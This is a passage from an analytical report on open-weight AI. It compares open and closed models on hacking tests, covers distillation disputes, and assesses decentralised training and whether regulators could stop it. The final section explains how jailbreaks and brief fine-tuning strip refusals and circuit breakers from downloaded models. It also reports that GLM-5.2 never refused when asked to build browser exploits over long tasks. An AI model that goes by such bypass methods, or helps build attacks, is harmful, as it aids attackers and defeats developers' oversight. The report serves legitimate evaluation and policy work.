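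The study also did not settle whether open models would match the latest advances. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps.

### American results and the test of Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently tested the same Z.ai model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

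To combine many tests into one number, CAISI used a method from educational testing. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale CAISI reports, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it 91% of the time if it were 400 points stronger.

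The separate scores show how much a lag can depend on the choice of test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Repairing public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
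| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

All three models score close to the maximum in mathematics, so that test no longer distinguishes them. GLM-5.2 is far behind on the last two tests.

Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. The British and American institutes tested it together before Moonshot published the weights and found it well ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result in that test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it for none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 on average.

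On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on the simulated network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven runs.

The average understates the importance of that single success, because an attacker may be able to retry. If the true success rate is 10% and runs are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation doesn't account for the fact that failed attempts might alert defenders on a real network. With only one success in ten runs, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access. They called the assessment preliminary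 because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability was based on ExploitBench alone.

In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking tests compiled by Epoch AI. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the closed frontier of June 2026 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither Kimi nor Mythos completed the hardest network. AISI judged that the lag between open and closed models had broadly held, while the ability available to everyone had risen.

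| Source | Open model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 months at release, 3 on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
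| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three harder networks | About 5 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag at different times. Epoch AI's hacking estimate compares "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from six to seven months ago (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That lag grows until a better open model comes out, whereas AISI's July figures measure the lag at the time of a model's release. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro three weeks after Epoch AI published its estimate.

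Estimates of the lag are also coarse, because an open model can only be compared with closed models that have already been released. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on one of AISI's tests, which implies a lag of four months, and Opus 4.5 on the other, which implies seven. The time between those two Claude releases accounts for the whole difference, so a modest change in performance can move the estimate by three months.

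How far open models trail the frontier depends on the task. They tend to be closest on short questions with a clear answer and further behind on long tasks, where one mistake can spoil the rest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, when its general index showed a lag of about four.

Evaluators also choose different closed models for comparison. Raschka counts only models the public can use, while the government institutes include the restricted-access Mythos Preview and test some models with their outer safeguards switched off. Small changes in set-up also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment and 24% in the joint test two weeks later.

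GLM-5.2 did better in commercial evaluations. According to Aspen Digital, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that it compared well with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, at half the cost. This does not contradict the ExploitBench result, because discovering a flaw is easier than building a working attack on a modern browser. But attackers who only need to find flaws may hardly have to wait for a downloadable model with abilities comparable to the frontier.

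The best-supported estimate is that open models match the hacking abilities of frontier models four to seven months later. Defenders should probably plan for the short end of that range, since an attacker can choose whichever open model and method work best.

### How distillation copies abilities

Open developers can catch up by doing their own research, by reading what others publish, or by distillation. Companies often use distillation on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who use it on a competitor's model without permission. It usually works like this:

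1. The developer collects requests that call for the ability it wants, such as programming problems or tasks that need a web browser.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the replies. The most useful replies include the teacher's reasoning and each action it took, as well as the answer.
3. It discards bad replies, for example by running the code to see if it works.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining replies one token at a time.
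5. It often continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student practises by itself and can improve on what it copied.

In the fourth step, training reduces this quantity:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the teacher's reply, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives that token, given everything before it. If the student gives the teacher's next token a 50% chance, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and at 90% it adds 0.11. Pre-training uses the same calculation, but the text here consists of a strong model's worked solutions to chosen problems.

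Distillation transfers skills well when the teacher's text displays them and the student already has the underlying knowledge, as with the Stanford team's s1 model. It transfers broad knowledge poorly, because even a huge collection of replies is small beside a pre-training data set. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has described involved 151 million exchanges. If each reply had 2,000 tokens, they would total 0.3 trillion tokens, about 2% of what Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B.

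A student model also cannot learn from replies that its teacher never gives. The Decoder suggests that this explains Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a data set built from Claude's replies would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few attacks. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot put less effort into hacking than into programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro's later success suggests that the filters were at most a temporary obstacle.

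Safeguards transfer badly when a developer trains a model on another model's replies. Filters, monitoring and account bans operate outside the original model, so training on its replies doesn't copy them. The replies do include refusals, but the developer can delete those before training. The main safety concern in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) is that a competitor can copy a model's abilities without building similarly strong safeguards.

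### The dispute over Kimi K3

American accusations began well before Kimi K3. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot, which focused on programming, tool use and multi-step tasks.

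In September Anthropic raised the number of companies it accused to seven. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, attributes the campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. It also reports that some companies used less direct methods, such as secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude or buying transcripts from resellers.

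On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on social media that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Stan, 2026, *White House*). He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, and made a separate allegation about banned chips.

Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied sarcastically that the company must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 quotes the reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

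Xia counts from the day Fable 5 returned after the US government's order. By Raschka's dates, the model first appeared around 9 June, three days before Anthropic switched it off, so customers had it for about 18 days in total before Kimi K3's release. That is far too short to pre-train a model of Kimi K3's size, so most of Kimi K3's knowledge cannot have come from Fable 5. But it is long enough to collect Fable 5's outputs and use them in a late round of fine-tuning. Xia's reply also does not address the earlier Claude models that Anthropic says Moonshot had already targeted.

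Others attacked the accusation on technical grounds. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers said evidence for it was lacking. 科技日报's *正听* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, called the claim amateurish and credited Kimi K3's performance to new methods for handling attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Moonshot says in its technical report that these and other changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for the previous Kimi model.

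Those inventions are good evidence that Moonshot can do original research, but they do not rule out distillation. A better architecture mostly makes pre-training more efficient, while distillation mostly improves post-training, and a company can do both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case that involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, so somebody was probably copying from these models by August. Nobody has shown publicly how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude.

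It is also unclear how much longer the lag would be for the Chinese industry as a whole without distillation. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of the practice on 8 September, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither their advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much it contributed.

### Anthropic's countermeasures

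On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers collected from Claude by around 90% to 99%. The safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle.

Hiding the reasoning makes sense because it is the most valuable part of a reply for training a student model. A student trained only on questions and final answers has to learn the steps between them itself, which takes more examples or more reinforcement learning. But final answers and working code are still useful for training, and a company cannot hide those from its customers.

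The effect on the lag will probably be smaller than one would expect from the percentages. A cut of 99% would still leave 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, and 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough for s1. Anthropic can count only the distillation it recognises, so its figures would omit distillers who have learned to look like ordinary customers. Competitors also keep the data they have already collected and can switch to distilling another company's model. If the measures work, later open models should take longer to match new Claude models, but it is too early to tell whether they do.

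### What a lag leaves out

Leading companies have unreleased models that are stronger than the ones they sell. Raschka notes that they may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about five months after Anthropic reached that level, although the gap between the two public releases was only two months.

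This hidden period also distorts the trend. If companies kept their best models private for longer, the public lag would shrink without any improvement in open models, so a shorter lag could mean that the leading companies had become more cautious.

Training for tests can make the lag look shorter too. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's programming ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test whose tasks could not have leaked into the training data. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by six percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. Some of the wider gap on PortBench must come from the tasks themselves, because Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on the public test but lost to it on the private one. Private tests are still a safer guide to how much time defenders have.

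People who want to work entirely on a home computer also wait longer. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

A single company's decision can change the lag abruptly. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model from any country was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one was 177 days behind. The overall lag would grow if Moonshot kept its next model closed, until another developer caught up. It would fall to zero on the day a leading American company published the weights of its best model.

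## Whether large models can be trained over the ordinary internet

If Moonshot and the few other companies behind the strongest open models stopped publishing them, people could try to train a replacement by pooling their own computers. They would need many chips, and they would have to cope with slow internet connections, because chips normally exchange data constantly during training.

### Why training normally needs fast links

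Most large training runs use data parallelism, in which several copies of the model each train on a different share of the data. At every step, each copy computes a gradient, which is a list of proposed changes to its weights. The copies must then exchange and average their gradients before any of them can continue, so that they all make the same change and begin the next step identical.

Links between machines in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, thousands of times less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. If each parameter's update takes 32 bits, and every machine has to send one full set of updates and receive another, a single exchange takes:

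$$\frac{2 \times (671 \times 10^{9}) \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^{6} \text{ bits per second}} \approx 716{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 8 \text{ days}$$

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, or roughly 235,000 steps. At eight days per step, the run would last about 5,000 years. A model could have only about 600 million parameters if each exchange had to finish within ten minutes.

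Unreliable machines are another problem. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B, or about one every three hours, even though it owned and maintained every machine. Volunteers' computers join and leave much more often, and in ordinary data-parallel training one missing machine makes all the others wait.

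### Training separately for longer

Most attempts to train over slow links build on a method from Google DeepMind, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced. It works in rounds:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each participant trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, often several hundred, without contacting the others.
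3. It compares its new weights with those it started from and sends out the difference.
4. The participants average these differences.
5. An "outer" update applies the averaged change to the starting weights. It also has momentum, meaning that it carries forward part of the direction of earlier rounds. Everyone then starts the next round from the result.

With $M$ participants, the last two steps are:

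$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} (\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \text{OuterOpt}(\theta_{\text{start}}, \Delta)$$

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two participants move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average change is -0.08, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.92. If earlier rounds also lowered it, momentum would move it slightly below 0.92.

In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a training step takes four seconds and an exchange of data between computers takes a minute. Computers that exchange data after every step spend only 6% of their time training, compared with 97% if they exchange it after every 500 steps.

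In the main experiment, eight participants trained a model of 150 million parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computation (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Perplexity was 2.9% higher when participants exchanged updates every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50.

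Adding participants brings diminishing returns. When Douillard and colleagues went from eight participants to 64, they used eight times as much computation, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. Epoch AI estimates from later research that going from one participant to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model. This extrapolates a long way from small experiments, but it suggests that a very large crowd would waste much of its computing power.

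### Sending less data

DiLoCo leaves the connection idle for most of each round and then sends everything at once. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanged them in turn, which cut the peak load on the connection by a factor of eight in a 24-layer model. They also let each copy keep training while a fragment was in transit, and found that updates arriving up to ten steps late raised the model's loss by less than 0.2%. Finally, they rounded each number they sent to four bits, with no measurable harm.

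With all three changes, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens reached the same loss as with ordinary training, while its copies exchanged 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the run would take under nine hours instead of 46 days. The experiment used only two copies of the model, so it does not show what happens with many contributors.

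For DeepSeek-V3, exchanging updates every 500 steps, with four bits per number instead of 32, would reduce the traffic by a factor of 4,000. The communication time would fall from 5,000 years to about 16 months, some of which would overlap with the computation. This estimate assumes that the methods work as well on a model hundreds of times larger than those in the experiments. It also assumes that every participant can hold the model in memory, which would take more than ten terabytes in ordinary training.

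Another way to reduce traffic is to send only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant divided its updates into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Participants recorded what they had left out and added it to later updates, so a small change that persisted would eventually be sent.

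The record is important because Douillard and colleagues found that discarding numbers damaged a model far more than rounding them. Lidin and colleagues compared their finished model with others trained on different data, so the comparison cannot show how much the compression reduced its quality.

### Splitting the model between machines

In all these methods, each participant needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Macrocosmos, which has a competing network, puts the cost at about $50 an hour in its post *Orion-100B* and objects that "almost no one can join".

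The alternative is to give each machine only a few of the model's layers. Each machine processes text with its own layers and passes the intermediate results to the next. After the last machine makes its prediction, the corrections travel back along the same route. The start-up Pluralis Research built its Agora system this way, and a participant could join with a single 24-gigabyte graphics card.

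The intermediate results are also large. In Pluralis's 8.6-billion-parameter model, each token has 5,120 numbers, so a passage of 4,096 tokens comes to 671 megabits at 32 bits per number. Sending that at 200 megabits a second takes more than three seconds each time. Pluralis therefore designed the model so that about 51 numbers per token were enough to reconstruct the rest exactly, which reduced the traffic a hundredfold. This design makes the model less flexible, since an unrestricted version of the same shape would have about 12 billion adjustable parameters. Avraham and colleagues found no harm to learning in tests at one billion parameters.

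Splitting a model across machines becomes more practical as models grow. Doubling the width of a model doubles the data that machines pass to each other but quadruples the computation each one does, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* takes splitting further by giving each part of the model its own training target, so no part has to wait for corrections from another. In a small test, the resulting model was nearly as good as one trained in the ordinary way. Quality still depended on updates arriving in time. On a simulated slow network where only 42% of updates arrived in time, the model's loss was 2.60, compared with 2.10 when all of them did.

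### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In pre-training, every prediction is used to calculate how the model's weights should change. Reinforcement learning changes the weights only after a program has scored many of the model's attempts at a problem. According to Kryś and colleagues, writing the attempts can easily take 1,000 times as many calculations as updating the weights.

Generating attempts with a model takes less memory than training it, and the machines doing it don't need to communicate with each other. A contributor downloads the current weights, runs the model, and sends back text and scores, which are far smaller than a set of gradients. A small central group of machines then updates the model. Attempts are still useful if they come from a version a few steps out of date, so contributors can keep working while they download the next one. Downloading a model of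 32 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes about 12 minutes at 700 megabits a second.

Prime Intellect tested this in 2025 by training INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. More than 800 contributed machines generated attempts at training problems, which took four times as much computation as updating the model. The logistics worked, but Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They could not tell whether this was due to decentralisation or to a more general weakness in this kind of training. Prime Intellect trained the next model, INTELLECT-3, in one central cluster.

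This approach has to start from a pre-trained model, so it cannot replace the large open developers. But it lets a group with scattered hardware improve a strong model that someone else has published.

### What the runs have produced

This table compares the four runs that have pre-trained language models of several billion parameters or more over the internet and for which enough detail has been published. The computation figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates that use the standard six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

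| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Who could contribute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200s | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Anyone with a suitable graphics card | Not reported |

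Covenant-72B is the strongest result. At least 70 participants contributed, about 17 at any one time, and a cryptocurrency network called Bittensor rewarded them. They alternated between 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so they spent 94.5% of the time training, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1.

Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on MMLU than LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023 with almost twice the computation. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). Covenant's developers had better public data than Meta did in 2023, which probably accounts for some of the good result. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes the model as one people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024, but "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

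Pluralis-8B is smaller but comes closer to the popular idea of decentralised training. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, 330 machines contributed to it, most of them with consumer graphics cards. About 60 took part at any time, and over the whole period machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster with the same rated computing power would have. However, all the machines together, including Pluralis's own, had the rated computing power of only about 40 H100s.

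Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model on a reliable cluster, and its learning curve was only slightly better. This is good evidence that unreliable contributors did little damage. It doesn't show that the compression was harmless, because the reference model used the same compression. The reference run was also less than half as long as the distributed one.

Other projects claim larger models. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, from a publication that covers Bittensor, calls Orion-100B the largest decentralised training run ever announced. Macrocosmos trained the 100-billion-parameter model on 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed of a central cluster. Even at their maximum rated speed, 48 A100s would need about 15 months to train such a model on a trillion tokens. The run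 is therefore better evidence of the speed of such a network than of the quality of the models it can finish training.

0G, another company, points to its DiLoCoX method, which reached 107 billion parameters in 2025, but describes it as a training framework, not a finished model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports a plan to train a far larger model on the network that produced Covenant-72B, following a dispute over the network's governance. Parameter counts are a poor way to rank such projects because a huge model trained on little data has used little computation and learned little.

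### Whether decentralised runs could catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier models. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, and frontier runs fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close after:

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln (20/5)} \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

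Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs would take five and a half years to catch up, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. That would happen around the end of 2030 or in 2031. The estimate is very sensitive to the growth rate. If decentralised runs grew tenfold a year, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take ten years.

Growth seems to have slowed since the forecast. Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, was below the top of the 2025 range, and Pluralis-8B was smaller still. One year is too short to establish a new trend, but these runs are not evidence that the earlier growth rate has continued.

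The weak point in the forecast is the supply of contributed chips. A tiny network can grow rapidly because it needs only another dozen participants to double in size. Epoch AI uses three comparisons to estimate how large such a network could become.

The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 40 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and similar to that used for frontier models of 2023 and 2024. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is very different from AI training, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the scale.

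A figure based on Bitcoin is much higher. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money would buy an AI data centre capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run. Mining machines cannot train AI models, however, so the figure shows only how much investment a network can attract if it pays its participants well.

Epoch AI also estimated that existing AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centre held less than 2% of that total, so a network that borrowed 1% would have about half the capacity of the largest site. But the chips' owners can rent them out or use them for their own work, so a network would have to offer something better.

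From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold. The range is wide because growth depends on whether the networks attract volunteers or investors. Volunteers at 612 internet addresses asked to join Pluralis's run, but it admitted machines from only 208 of them. It refused most requests because the run was already full. Small runs may therefore find enough volunteers, but a frontier run would need the equivalent of many thousands of H100s for months.

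Anyone who could afford to pay contributors at that scale could rent or build a data centre instead. At the pace that Lidin and colleagues report, Covenant-72B would have taken about 80 days to train. An average of 24 participants were active, including some whose work the network did not use. At $50 an hour each, their machines would have cost more than $2 million. A run 1,000 times larger would cost over $2 billion at the same rate, not counting the efficiency lost by adding participants.

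Any improvement in the techniques that help volunteers pool graphics cards can also help leading companies such as Google combine data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that keeps training when some of its chips fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for the best version of ordinary training. Real models of up to nine billion parameters trained with the system performed as well as those trained in the usual way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method was also used to train a model of 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of two to five gigabits a second.

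Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralised runs will not reach the frontier this decade therefore looks sound, and the evidence from 2026 strengthens it. But a network that stays far behind the frontier could still train dangerous models later, because better algorithms and chips keep reducing the number of machines needed to train a model with a given ability.

### Detecting and stopping a decentralised run

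A training run spread over many ordinary sites has no single large building for governments to find, so Kryś and colleagues expect both distributed and decentralised training to make detection harder. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* raised this concern early and argued that it weakened the case for rules based on computation. However, it considered training on millions of personal devices unlikely.

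Losing visibility into training would affect the strictest compute limits first. Covenant-72B used less than 5% of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but nearly half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. A network the size of Folding@home could exceed both thresholds. Epoch AI concludes more generally that decentralised projects limit how small a model governments can regulate if enforcement relies on finding large data centres.

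No single party could stop a fully decentralised run. In the kind of network Kryś and colleagues describe, participants check each other's work, exchange weights directly, and give newcomers the instructions and data they need to join. Because the run would not depend on any one participant, it would continue if a court ordered one to stop, just as it would if one lost power.

The existing runs have relied on central components. Pluralis admitted every machine through its own central service and could change the entry rules during the run. It also ran all the machines that held the first and last layers of the model, so it could have ended training by switching them off. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator chose whose updates to use in each round, partly to keep out corrupted contributions, and participants exchanged their updates through storage provided by the company Cloudflare. Google's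 system has a central synchroniser.

Developers are working to remove some of these central parts. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), for example, lets participants mix their weights approximately with those of their peers instead of synchronising with everyone at once. Each such change makes a run more robust to accidents and harder for a regulator to stop. But a run without a central synchroniser can still have a company that writes the software, pays the participants and decides when to start. The company is harder to remove than the synchroniser, because someone has to persuade people to spend money on the same model.

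Covenant's developers cannot recall the weights they published, but serving a large model to many users still normally takes a data centre, where a government can intervene. Kryś and colleagues warn that a peer-to-peer network could serve the model as well as train it, which would remove this chance to intervene too. The developers of BlockTrain have already run a test network of up to 76 billion parameters split across three machines on the public internet.

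Pluralis wants to go further and prevent anyone from having the complete weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way for participants to train and run a model together without any of them being able to assemble a working copy. People could use the model only through the network, which would prevent the leaks and private modifications that make ordinary open weights dangerous. But no participant could withdraw the model alone. If it proved harmful, enough participants would have to agree to stop running it, including those earning money from it.

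These methods reduce the need for fast connections but not for chips, which is the best reason to doubt that they will soon put frontier training beyond control. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead for that reason, and they think export controls on chips are still relevant. Writing in Transformer, Heim and Pilz add that anyone building a frontier-scale network from smaller data centres would still need sites too large to keep secret, and major construction to lay fibre-optic cable between them.

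This argument is strong for frontier pre-training and weaker for less demanding training. Covenant-72B was trained over existing internet connections, and a participant needed only eight chips to join. Reinforcement learning puts even less load on the network. Control over large concentrations of chips can therefore keep decentralised groups from reaching the frontier for some years, but it cannot reliably stop them from training models as capable as the frontier models of two or three years earlier.

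## What happens to safeguards and hidden flaws when models are copied and changed

A group that cannot train a strong model can download one. The developer's safeguards then matter only if they are included in the download and still work after any changes the group makes.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer's service | Lost |
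| Filters on requests and answers | The developer's service | Lost unless the new operator adds its own |
| Withdrawal or correction of the model | The developer's service | Reaches only people who choose to update |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Present at first, but cheap to remove |
| Missing knowledge | The weights | Someone has to teach the model what it lacks |

AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor and filter its use. Companies that run the model can still add their own filters. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral that screens text and images against written rules. This kind of filter helps a business that wants its chatbot to behave well, but it doesn't stop an operator who wants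 harmful answers.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google. These are prompts that get a model to answer many kinds of request it would normally refuse. Unlike the developer of an open model, a closed developer that learns of a jailbreak can block it for every customer.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

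Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of requests it should decline. This changes which reply the model is likely to give, but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little more training can therefore bring those abilities back. Researchers have tried to make safeguards more resistant to tampering, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer, consistently undo the existing methods.

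An attacker may not even need to do this work, since people already publish "uncensored" versions of many open models.

Users can also remove safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for ordinary purposes, and standard tests often failed to reveal the change. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. A company that trains a model on its own documents could therefore weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

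### How well Z.ai's models refuse

CAISI tested the refusals built into GLM-5.2 by running the downloaded weights on its own servers without extra filters. It sent the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as planning an attack or evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed.

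The model behaved differently when CAISI gave it long technical tasks. In ten tasks from ExploitBench, it had up to 300 turns to build an attack on a browser engine, and it never refused. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with hacking when a request is not openly malicious. Any developer would find this hard to fix, because a security engineer checking a repair may ask for the same work as a criminal.

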